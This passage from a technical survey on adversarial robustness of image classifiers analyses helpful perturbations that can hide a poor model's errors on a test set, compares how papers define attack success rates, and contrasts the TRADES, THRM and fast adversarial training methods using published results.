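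In the cat example, the logits of "dog" and "cat" differ by $\log(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$, and those of "dog" and "deer" by $\log(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.79$. If the budget allows the attacker to change the difference between any two logits by at most 1, the attacker can change the prediction to "cat" but not to "deer".

This explanation is hard to test on networks with standard training, because an attack can change their predictions to almost any label. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on random labels. Its clean accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing, so its outputs did not usefully favor the true label. The helpful attack still raised its accuracy to 100%. It even raised the accuracy of an untrained network with fully connected layers from 8.56% to 99.56%.

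Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well enough that the choice of target label affects the success rate. Tao and colleagues attacked their misclassified images again, aiming all of them at one fixed label, and repeated this for each label in turn. The attacks succeeded much more often when aimed at the true label than at a fixed one, especially on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which fits the explanation.

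Part of the pattern may come from how successes were counted. For each misclassified image, the fixed targets include the true label and the label the network already predicts, and the latter presumably counts as a success even if the attack changes nothing. These are two of the ten targets on CIFAR-10. For the PGD-trained network, they would add about 18 points to the average success rate over the fixed labels, compared with less than one point on TinyImageNet. The comparison therefore understates the true label's advantage on CIFAR-10, and the bigger contrast on datasets with more labels doesn't prove that the advantage is bigger there.

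Comparing the true label with a fixed label is also a weak test. "Ship" is an unlikely alternative for most pictures of animals, so it isn't surprising that the true label does better. A stricter test would compare the true label with the most likely of the remaining wrong labels for each image. If the true label still did better, its place in the model's ranking couldn't be the whole explanation.

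*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that a label's rank matters. Its attacks needed larger perturbations when they targeted labels further down the classifier's ranking, from second place to fifth. The paper then attacks the altered image a second time to recover the correct label, which worked less often as the first perturbation grew. However, these mistakes were created by an attack, and mistakes on clean images may behave differently.

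Some of the clean images a model misclassifies are probably close to the point where the true answer changes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) trained classifiers to recognise whether a drawn curve crosses itself, and estimated each drawing's distance from that point. Among the misclassified drawings, 53% were very close to it, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings. In many of the misclassified drawings, the crossing is hard for a person to spot. The distances are in a latent space, a compressed description of the images, so they aren't comparable to a pixel budget.

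### Test sets that hide mistakes

Tao and colleagues present their results mainly as a security risk. Someone who wants a poor model to pass an inspection could add helpful perturbations to the test images. Checking the images and labels by hand would not reveal this, because the perturbations are too faint to notice and the labels would still be correct. In their example, a model must reach 99.9% accuracy before deployment. Three ResNet-18 networks with clean accuracies of about 10%, 11% and 94% all reach 100% on the altered CIFAR-10 test set.

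They imagine the perturbations appearing in images collected from the internet or on a street sign along the route of a self-driving car's official test. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also shows that helpful perturbations in the training images can undermine adversarial training.

Adversarial training reduces the risk from altered test images but doesn't remove it. With altered test images, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network would appear to have 96.92% clean accuracy instead of 84.08%. The attacker needs access to the finished network in all these experiments, so a test set that nobody can alter after training is safe from this version of the attack. Perturbations made for one network might also work on another, but the paper doesn't settle this.

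It also leaves open whether an attacker could make a poor model's robust accuracy look high. There is a limit to how far this can go if the tester's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. The original image then lies within the tester's budget around the altered one. If the classifier gets the original wrong, the altered image has at least one perturbation that causes a mistake, so it can't count as robustly correct. True robust accuracy on the altered test set therefore can't exceed clean accuracy on the original one. For the PGD-trained network, this limit is 84.08%. (A measured value could still be higher if the tester's attack fails to find the way back.)

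An altered test set would also mislead a tester who wants to separate the classifier's existing mistakes from those the attack causes. Each hidden mistake looks correct before the tester's attack and becomes wrong under it, so the tester would blame the attack for a mistake the classifier had already made on the original image.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments or a measurement of prediction stability on adversarially trained models from 2025 or 2026, although a thorough search might find one. The ceilings in the table are for networks that are several years old and much less accurate than the best current ones.

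Common test designs partly explain the gap in the evidence, because they leave out images the model already misclassifies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, attacks only correctly classified images and counts the rest as wrong when it calculates accuracy under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, also excludes misclassified images from its step-by-step analysis. Neither paper therefore shows how easily a wrong prediction changes.

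The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has a clean error of 6.4%, so its stable errors can't exceed 6.4 points. If the helpful attack corrected the same share of this model's mistakes as it did for the PGD-trained ResNet-18, the limit would fall to about 1.2 points. This is only a guess, because the two-network comparison above shows how much that share depends on training. Measuring the share would take little computing time, since the model gets only about 640 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong.

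## Separating clean error from vulnerability in published results

Most papers on robust classifiers report each model's clean accuracy and some measure of its performance under attack. Readers can often use these two numbers to work out how many of the failures were inputs the model already misclassified before the attack. They first need to know what the second number measures, because papers use the same name for different quantities.

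### One experiment, five success rates

In the earlier test set of 1,000 images, 520 stayed correct, 280 became wrong, 120 were stable errors, 30 were corrected errors and 50 were shifted errors. The attack broke 280 of the 800 initially correct answers, so its success rate is 35%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses this definition of success rate.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of misclassified images by the size of the whole dataset, so clean errors raise the rate. The rate is 45% if the tester counts wrong labels on the images the attack returned, and 48% if the tester counts every clean error as a successful attack, including the 30 that the attack corrected.

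*RDI* (2025) proposes a way to estimate robustness without running an attack. It divides errors by the number of adversarial samples to get a success rate, and calls one minus that rate "adversarial accuracy". The definition leaves unclear whether the samples include altered versions of images that the model already got wrong. Including them gives a success rate of 45%, while excluding them gives 35%.

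Djilani and colleagues define success as any changed prediction, which gives 36%.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, also use the term "adversarial accuracy", but for the share of inputs whose prediction no perturbation changes. That is prediction stability, 64% in the example. (A solver can check every perturbation of a decision tree's input, so their values can be exact.) They then define a success rate by dividing this share by clean accuracy:

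$$1 - \frac{A + C}{A + B} = \frac{B - C}{A + B}$$

The example gives 20% because stable errors offset some of the broken answers. The rate is negative when stable errors outnumber broken answers. It is −64% for the steady classifier described earlier, which has 55% clean accuracy and 90% stability. Even with an attack budget of zero, the success rate against a model with 80% clean accuracy is −25%.

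Gerlach and colleagues choose the attack budget by adjusting it until the success rate is about 10%. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, the printed formula, which uses stability, reaches 10% when the attack can change 28% of all predictions. If the formula used robust accuracy instead, it would reach 10% when the attack had made correct predictions wrong on only 8% of all images. If their code follows the printed formula, the resulting budget will be larger than a reader would expect.

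A formula can also appear to include clean errors when the experiment excludes them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) averages errors over all inputs in its dataset, but by default that dataset consists of 500 inputs that every system compared gets right before the attack.

### Converting one number into another

The table shows how to get robust accuracy from each published rate if the paper also gives clean accuracy on the same images.

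| Published rate | Formula | Example | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Broken answers, out of correct answers | $B/(A+B)$ | 35% | clean accuracy × (1 − rate) |
| Fall in accuracy | $B$ | 28% | clean accuracy − rate |
| Errors out of all images, counting every clean error | $1 - A$ | 48% | 1 − rate |
| Wrong labels on returned images, out of all images | $1 - A - D$ | 45% | at most 1 − rate |
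| Changed predictions, out of all images | $B + D + E$ | 36% | at least clean accuracy − rate |
| One minus stability divided by clean accuracy | $(B-C)/(A+B)$ | 20% | at most clean accuracy × (1 − rate) |

The last three rows give only limits. For changed predictions there is also an upper limit, 1 − rate, which is the model's stability.

Some papers don't report enough to calculate robust accuracy or stability. A success rate over correctly classified images can be converted into robust accuracy only if the paper also gives clean accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy together don't determine stability. A rate measured only on images that several models all classify correctly can't be converted into any one model's robust accuracy, because it leaves out the other images that model classifies correctly.

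*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also reports the distortion needed to cause errors on 90% of the correctly classified images. At that distortion, robust accuracy is a tenth of clean accuracy. This figure does not determine robust accuracy at smaller budgets.

### Where robust ImageNet classifiers fail

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares robust classifiers with human judgments. It also lists the accuracy of 21 robust ImageNet models on one random sample of 1,000 images, using AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The first three columns below give the paper's results for its four main models, and the other columns are calculated from them. All values are percentages.

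| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Wrong when clean | Broken by attack | Correct answers kept | Possible stability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 59.4 | 42.2–71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 25.3 | 25.0 | 66.5 | 49.7–75.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 76.3 | 60.1–81.3 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 78.2 | 62.3–82.6 |

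Swin-L misclassifies 20.3% of the images before the attack and 37.7% under attack. A perfect defence that did not change its clean predictions would raise robust accuracy to 79.7% at most. Clean errors make up between 40% and 55% of the failures under attack for all 21 models. For 14 of them, clean errors outnumber the correct predictions that the attack made wrong, though sometimes only by a few images.

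The split also shows where an improvement comes from. Swin-L's robust accuracy is 20.1 points higher than ResNet-101's. Better clean accuracy accounts for 8.7 of those points, or about 43%, and the other 11.4 come from losing fewer correct answers to the attack.

Reznik and colleagues don't report stability, so the last column gives its possible range, from robust accuracy to robust accuracy plus clean error. Only the upper end is also a bound on the true stability on these images.

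The AutoAttack results of Djilani and colleagues might seem to narrow this range. They report a success rate of 25.98% for Swin-L and define success as a changed prediction, which would make its stability 74.0%. But the figure may really be a rate over correctly classified images. In that case, dividing Swin-L's leaderboard robust accuracy by the share of attacks that failed should give its clean accuracy:

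$$\frac{59.56\%}{1 - 0.2598} = 80.5\%$$

Reznik and colleagues measured 79.7% on their sample. For ConvNeXt-L, the same calculation gives 79.0%, and they measured 78.8%. For a WideResNet-50-2 trained by Salman and colleagues, it gives 66.8%, and Reznik and colleagues measured 70.5%. If the rates counted changed predictions over all images, matches this close would require AutoAttack to change wrong predictions about as often as right ones. That is possible, but the rates seem more likely to leave out the clean errors, in which case they contain no information about stability.

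### A change of ranking

The order of two other models in the list depends on the measure. They are XCiT-S12, a small transformer network, and a WideResNet-50-2, a convolutional network that RobustBench lists under Chen (2024).

| | XCiT-S12 | Chen's WideResNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 43.1% | 42.4% |
| Correct answers kept, AutoAttack | 57.9% | 60.9% |
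| Robust accuracy, PGD with 100 steps | 46.0% | 48.4% |

XCiT-S12 has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than Chen's WideResNet, but it keeps a smaller share of its correct answers because it gets more clean inputs right to begin with. Under PGD, the WideResNet leads on both measures. AutoAttack lowers the WideResNet's robust accuracy by another 6.0 points, compared with 2.9 for XCiT-S12.

These differences may be too small to mean anything on 1,000 images. If a model's true rate is $p$, its measured rate on $n$ random images has a standard error of

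$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 43.1%, the standard error is 1.57 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.1 points. If each model were tested on its own random sample, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be ±4.3 points, about six times the observed difference of 0.7 points.

Both models were tested on the same images, however, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. If a sample contains many easy images, every model scores higher on it, and this shared increase partly cancels when we subtract one score from another. The sample of 1,000 images used here seems to have been easy in this way. The table by Djilani and colleagues also gives RobustBench scores, measured on 5,000 images, for four of these models, and all four scored between 1.4 and 2.7 points higher on the sample of 1,000.

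A paired comparison uses only the images on which the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model classifies robustly and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy is $(b - c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here $b - c$ is 431 − 424 = 7. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split of 8 to 1 would then be significant at the 5% level (two-sided p = 0.039), but a split of 9 to 2 would not (p = 0.065). The 0.7-point difference is therefore significant only if the two models disagree on at most nine of the 1,000 images under attack. This is hardly plausible, since they disagree on at least 49 of the clean images, so the robust accuracies here don't justify ranking one model above the other.

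The totals are enough to show that the models differ in clean accuracy. XCiT-S12 misclassifies 255 clean images and Chen's WideResNet 304, so at most 559 images are misclassified by exactly one model. Even with no shared errors, a split at least as uneven as 304 to 255 would have a probability of about 4% if the models were equally accurate, and any overlap in their errors makes that probability lower.

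The shares of correct answers kept differ by 3.1 points. If the two shares were independent, the interval on that difference would be ±5.1 points, so it wouldn't be significant. With pairing, it would be significant only if the sampling errors of the two shares had a correlation of at least about 0.63. The correlation might be that high, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Someone with the labels for each image could run a bootstrap by drawing 1,000 images from the sample with replacement, recalculating both shares, and repeating this several thousand times to see how much their difference varies.

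The totals support only the conclusion that XCiT-S12 is more accurate on clean images. Even this deserves some caution, because I chose this pair from the 210 possible pairs of 21 models for its change in ranking. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, since there is only one trained copy of each model.

### Robust accuracy or the share of correct answers kept?

Djilani and colleagues object to robust accuracy because it depends partly on clean accuracy. The same objection applies to curves that plot robust accuracy against the budget. As Cinà and colleagues point out, each curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, so the area under it doesn't fairly compare models whose clean accuracies differ.

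The share of correct answers kept avoids this, but it can rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the model in the 1,000-image example is retrained and now misclassifies 200 of its 280 fragile images even without an attack. Its clean accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and its robust accuracy stays at 52%. The share of correct answers it keeps rises from 65% to 87%, although it does no better on any image.

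The share is also computed on different images for each model. Before the attack, XCiT-S12 has 745 correct answers and Chen's WideResNet has 696. The extra images are probably harder, and harder images may be easier to attack. Suppose XCiT-S12 gets right all 696 images that the WideResNet does, plus 49 more, and the attack breaks all 49. On the 696 shared images, XCiT-S12 would then keep 61.9% of its correct answers and the WideResNet 60.9%. This would reverse the models' ranking on this measure, with the same predictions.

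Testing only images that every model gets right, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues do, removes this objection. It suits their study of whether an attack built for one system also works on another. But the result depends on which models are compared, since adding a weak one removes every image it gets wrong and probably leaves an easier set. The method also doesn't count a model's correct answers on images that any other model gets wrong.

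I would rank models for use under attack by robust accuracy, because users need correct answers and every model faces the same images. The share of correct answers kept under attack is more useful for finding out why a model fails, ideally alongside the same share on a common subset of images. Readers can calculate the overall share themselves when a paper gives clean and robust accuracy for the same images, so reporting both measures takes almost no extra work.

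### Clean accuracy lost to robust training

Separating clean errors from errors caused by the attack can make a defence look better than it is, because the defence may have caused some of the clean errors. Bunzel measured how much lower clean accuracy is for 186 robust models from RobustBench than for models with ordinary training. The table combines his averages with the earlier split, in percentage points.

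| Dataset and budget | Models | Wrong when clean | Broken by attack | Clean accuracy below the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.5 | 34.1 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 33.4 | 34.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 8.5 |

The average robust ImageNet model misclassifies 53.3% of images under attack. The attack causes 26.4 points of this error, and the other 26.9 points are clean error, meaning images the model gets wrong even without an attack. The same architecture with ordinary training has a clean error rate of about 18.4%, so the robust model has about 8.5 points of extra clean error.

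The gap may partly reflect training differences unrelated to robustness, because Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinary models from published papers and model collections instead of training matched pairs. He found exact architecture matches for all 30 ImageNet models but for only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models. The average gap for those 10 is 14.0 points rather than 17.5. The gap is also a net figure, because a robust model may correctly classify some images that the ordinary one gets wrong.

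The average robust ImageNet model is 17.9 points behind the best ordinary model of any architecture in clean accuracy, and even the ten most robust are 13.1 points behind on average. The average clean accuracy of robust models did rise, from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Bunzel wants papers to report the gap routinely. I think this is right, because readers can't otherwise tell how many clean errors came with the defence.

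### A minimal report

The five counts are the most useful numbers a paper can report, because readers can calculate every rate in this section from them, except those on a common subset. The description of the attack should also name the software library, because the same attack can perform differently in different libraries. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks they tested. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

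The number and size of the attack steps matter too. For CIFAR-10, *RDI* uses a budget of 0.1 and ten PGD steps of 0.0025. Together, the steps can change a colour value by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget, so the attack can't search most of the allowed space. Readers can see this only because the paper reports the budget, the number of steps and the step size.

A complete report can fit in a short table. The values here are invented, and the intervals are for 95% confidence.

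| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000, drawn at random from the test set |
| Budget | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
| Attack | APGD against the predicted label, 100 steps, 5 restarts, with loss, step-size rule, library and version |
| Stays correct | 520 |
| Becomes wrong | 280 |
| Stable errors | 120 |
| Corrected errors | 30 |
| Shifted errors | 50 |
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% ± 2.5 |
| Robust accuracy | 52.0% ± 3.1 |
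| Prediction stability | 64.0% ± 3.0 |
| Clean accuracy of the same architecture with ordinary training | 88.0% |
| Data file | image number, true label, clean prediction and prediction under attack |

The data file lets other researchers run paired comparisons with their own models, provided they test the same images.

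## Training for correct labels or for unchanged predictions

The loss a network minimises during training affects how many mistakes it makes and how easily an attack can change those mistakes. PGD training rewards predicting the true label under attack, which robust accuracy measures. TRADES rewards predicting the true label on clean images and penalises any change in the output under attack, which is closer to prediction stability. Tao and colleagues' method, THRM, penalises the changes that would correct a mistake.

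### Three losses

In PGD training, the loss for one image $x$ with true label $y$ is the highest cross-entropy within the budget:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y)$$

PGD searches for the altered image with the highest loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the image PGD finds. Silva and Najafirad note in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that this training does not guarantee robustness, because the search can miss the highest-loss image.

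TRADES uses cross-entropy only on the clean image and adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \text{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two such lists are identical and positive otherwise. The formula follows Tao and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$. The search for $x'$ starts from a tiny random displacement because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD could not move from there.

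The true label $y$ doesn't appear in the penalty. Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce the boundary error, which counts only correct predictions that an attack can change. To get a quantity that a computer can minimise, they replaced this error with an upper bound that doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. The penalty therefore discourages changes to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

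THRM, short for Trade-off for Hypocritical Risk Minimization, has the same form as TRADES but uses a different altered image:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x_{\text{hyp}})\big), \qquad x_{\text{hyp}} = \arg\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y)$$

The helpful attack looks for $x_{\text{hyp}}$, the image that maximizes the probability of the true label. The penalty is meant to stop small perturbations from hiding the network's mistakes.

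### What each loss does to a mistake

In the earlier example, a network labels a picture of a cat "dog". Suppose the budget allows only two perturbations, one harmful and one helpful.

| | Dog | Cat | Deer | Loss against "cat" | KL from the clean output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Harmful perturbation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.074 |
| Helpful perturbation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.090 |

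PGD training uses the harmful perturbation because the loss is highest there. That loss falls only when the correct label, "cat", becomes more probable, so training does not reward the network for keeping the answer "dog" unchanged.

TRADES uses the helpful perturbation in this case because it changes the output more. With a weight of 6, the total loss is 1.20 + 6 × 0.090 = 1.74. If the network gave its clean output for every perturbation in the budget, the loss would fall to 1.20, even though the answer would still be "dog". If it gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every perturbation, the loss would be 0.11. The TRADES loss is therefore lowest for a stable correct answer, higher for a stable mistake and highest for an unstable mistake.

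THRM always uses the helpful perturbation, so here its loss equals that of TRADES. On an image where the harmful perturbation changed the output more, TRADES would penalise that change and THRM would not.

A network can also reduce the penalty in TRADES or THRM to zero by giving every image the same output. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the example with alternating strips, TRADES tends towards the most accurate classifier as the weight on the penalty shrinks, and towards the one that always outputs "positive" as the weight grows.

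The losses thus suggest that, as the weight increases, networks trained with TRADES should make more errors on clean inputs, and a larger share of those errors should be hard to correct. Robust accuracy should rise at first, then fall once the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in stability. The errors of networks trained with THRM should also be hard to correct, but their correct predictions should be less stable under attack than those of networks trained with TRADES.

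### Raising the weight

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested weights from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10. As the weight increased, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy was already present at a weight of 1, where it reached 44.7%. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the loss depends on how hard the task is.

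Tao and colleagues tried weights up to 100, and robust accuracy was still rising at 100. They trained one ResNet-18 per weight, with the same budget of 8/255 as before. The first three columns of results below are theirs, for CIFAR-10. The last two use the ceiling on stable errors from the helpful attack. All values are percentages.

| Method | Weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Mistakes corrected | Most stable errors possible | Highest possible stability |
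|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TRADES | 1 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 90.6 | 1.1 | 49.4 |
| TRADES | 5 | 82.1 | 53.3 | 76.8 | 4.2 | 57.5 |
| TRADES | 10 | 79.5 | 53.4 | 69.8 | 6.2 | 59.6 |
| TRADES | 20 | 75.7 | 52.8 | 59.7 | 9.8 | 62.6 |
| TRADES | 40 | 72.0 | 51.1 | 49.4 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| TRADES | 100 | 65.8 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 20.7 | 68.5 |
| THRM | 1 | 94.1 | 7.5 | 94.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| THRM | 10 | 90.1 | 27.8 | 93.0 | 0.7 | 28.5 |
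| THRM | 40 | 81.2 | 40.8 | 69.1 | 5.8 | 46.6 |
| THRM | 100 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 14.2 | 57.7 |

With TRADES, robust accuracy peaks at a weight of about 10 and then falls by 5.7 points, while the upper limit on stability keeps rising. The attack success rate also falls, from 33% at a weight of 10 to 27% at 100, so the networks keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack. Robust accuracy still drops because they give fewer correct answers before the attack.

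The number of mistakes that the helpful attack could not correct grew 18-fold between weights 1 and 100, because clean error almost tripled and the share of mistakes left uncorrected rose from 9% to 61%. Both changes fit the prediction, but they don't prove that stability rose after robust accuracy peaked, because the ceiling is only an upper limit on stability.

THRM also behaves largely as its loss suggests. On CIFAR-10, THRM with a weight of 40 has almost the same clean accuracy as TRADES with a weight of 6. The helpful attack corrects 69% of THRM's mistakes and 75% of TRADES's, but THRM's robust accuracy is 12.5 points lower. Tao and colleagues also tried the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which still corrected a smaller share of THRM's mistakes than of TRADES's.

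It is more surprising that THRM gives any robustness to harmful perturbations. Tao and colleagues suggest that it may reduce how quickly the network's outputs can change. A more specific explanation is that a helpful perturbation can't change a correct prediction but can make the network more confident in it, which the KL divergence in the loss also penalises. For example, if a perturbation raises the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.95 in a two-label problem, the divergence is 0.32, although the predicted label stays the same. THRM therefore makes the output change less around correctly classified images as well. If a small step in one direction hardly raises the true label's logit, a small step in the opposite direction usually hardly lowers it.

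On CIFAR-100, two of the networks are close to a controlled comparison:

| | TRADES, weight 1 | THRM, weight 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 64.05% | 64.03% |
| Robust accuracy (PGD) | 24.72% | 25.84% |
| Mistakes corrected | 80.0% | 32.8% |
| Most stable errors possible | 7.2% | 24.2% |

The two networks have similar clean and robust accuracy, but the helpful attack corrects only a third of THRM's mistakes and most of the other network's. THRM is trained to resist exactly this attack, so a predicted-label attack, which accepts any of the 99 other labels, might still change many of its wrong predictions. The robust accuracies are also uncertain, because PGD can overestimate the robustness of TRADES networks with a low weight, and Tao and colleagues didn't check either network with AutoAttack.

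PGD training has no term for stability, so its networks' mistakes should be easier to correct than those of networks trained with TRADES. The earlier comparison of the two methods found this on every dataset except TinyImageNet, but the differences were only three to six points. Tao and colleagues attribute the exception to the low weight of 6 on TRADES's stability term, and raising it to 20 cuts the share of TinyImageNet mistakes corrected from 52% to 42%. The small differences make sense because a network that gives the true label everywhere around each training image also gives an unchanging label there, so the two aims differ only where the network fails to learn the true label.

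TRADES and THRM also differ in how well they protect against poisoned training images. Tao and colleagues slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that each carried misleading traces of another class, but left the labels correct. A network with ordinary training then classified only 11% of normal test images correctly. TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 87%, while THRM reached 15% with a weight of 5 and needed a weight of 20 to reach 84%. TRADES makes the network ignore small harmful changes, including the misleading traces, whereas THRM does so only as a side effect of a heavy penalty.

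### Training on images without labels

Because the penalty in TRADES doesn't use the true label, a developer can compute it on any image. Zhang and colleagues point this out and mention several groups that were exploring unlabelled data in 2019. With $n$ labelled images and $m$ unlabelled ones, the training loss could be

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n+m} \sum_{i=1}^{n+m} \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \text{KL}\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

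The network learns the correct labels from the labelled images, and it learns from all the images to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly. More images help with the second task because a network that is stable around its training images can still be unstable around new ones.

Training on unlabelled images can improve robust accuracy, even though the images can't show whether a stable prediction is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, clean accuracy was 80%, robust accuracy 52% and stability 64%. Suppose this training raises stability to 74% without changing the clean predictions. Only 8% of the test images had wrong predictions that the attack could change, so at most eight of the ten percentage points gained can come from wrong predictions becoming stable. At least two must come from correct predictions becoming stable, which raises robust accuracy to at least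 54%. If all ten do, it reaches 62%.

PGD training can't use unlabelled images directly, because its loss needs a label. A developer could first label them with a trained classifier, but if that classifier is wrong about 20% of the images, PGD training will teach the new network to give those wrong labels throughout the perturbation budget. TRADES compares the network's output on the altered image with its current output on the original, so the answer being stabilised can still improve as the network learns from the labelled images. If the network never learns the right answer, TRADES will stabilise a wrong one.

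For either method, the unlabelled images should resemble those the classifier will be used on. Stable predictions on pictures of furniture are of little use if the classifier is meant to recognise animals and vehicles.

### Mistakes in the training set

Researchers disagree about how strongly to attack training images that the network misclassifies. Gui and colleagues credit MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training, 2020) with showing that these images matter for robustness. MART trains with a multi-step attack and adds a loss term that treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently.

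Gui and colleagues ran a related test with single-step fast adversarial training. They trained one network with attacks on all images, one with attacks only on the images it currently classified correctly, and one with attacks only on those it misclassified, leaving any other images clean. Attacks on misclassified images made training less stable, but leaving those images clean led to lower robust accuracy than attacking every image.

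The network trained with attacks only on misclassified images did worse than the one trained with attacks only on correctly classified images. This is weak evidence about which kind of image is more useful to attack, because a reasonably accurate network misclassifies far fewer images than it classifies correctly, so the first network was trained on far fewer attacks.

### When the training attack starts to help

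Robustness sometimes collapses during fast adversarial training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 run that Gui and colleagues examined, with a budget of 8/255, this happened at epoch 91. The single-step attack suddenly stopped turning correct predictions into wrong ones and began correcting the predictions for most of the misclassified images. Gui and colleagues call this label flipping.

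A single-step attack can lower the loss it is meant to raise, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. The step covers the whole distance at once and may land well beyond the peak. PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step, so it can still find the harmful perturbations in between. Once the single-step attack fails, the network trains on altered images that are as easy to classify as clean ones, or easier, so it no longer learns to resist PGD.

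The timing doesn't show that label flipping causes the collapse. Both could follow from a change in the network that makes the gradient misleading. Gui and colleagues came closer to testing a cause by discarding attacked images according to their loss. Their results include robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end:

| Loss of the attacked images kept | Images kept, about | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
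|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 10 | 50,000 | 43.3% | 1.2% |
| 0 to 5 | 49,800 | 44.1% | 1.4% |
| 0 to 4.5 | 49,500 | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| 0 to 3 | 31,000 | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 0.5 or more | 40,000 | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 or more | 25,000 | 50.9% | 50.8% |

Discarding about 500 images with a loss above 4.5, or 1% of the training set, prevented the collapse. A loss of 4.5 means that the network gives the true label a probability of only 1.1%. Discarding the easier half of the images and keeping all the hardest ones also prevented the collapse. This gave the highest robust accuracy in the test, although clean accuracy at the best point was about three points lower than with all the images. The hardest images therefore can't cause a collapse on their own. They may do harm only in combination with many attacked images that have become easy for the network.

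### Weaker attacks on uncertain images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a strong attack on an image the network already misclassifies reinforces the error. The network may then learn to recognise traces of the perturbation instead of the object. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and sorted each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 for the most confident quarter caused no collapse, but doubling it for the least confident quarter made collapse more likely.

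In a finer test, halving the budget to 4/255 for only the four least confident images in each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 0.41. Another test changed the training target for the 16 least confident images to penalize the most probable wrong label. This raised clean accuracy by 1.18 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.40, with little change under Carlini–Wagner.

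The full method, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), combines both ideas. It lowers the budget to as little as 4/255 for the least confident images and raises it to as much as 12/255 for the most confident. With the default settings, only about eight images at each end of a batch's confidence ranking get a budget that differs much from 8/255. The printed formula gives these budgets only if the ranking starts with the least confident image, but the paper describes a ranking that starts with the most confident. When the network misclassifies an attacked image, DDG also strengthens the true label in the training target, weakens the most probable wrong label and increases the penalty for changes in the output.

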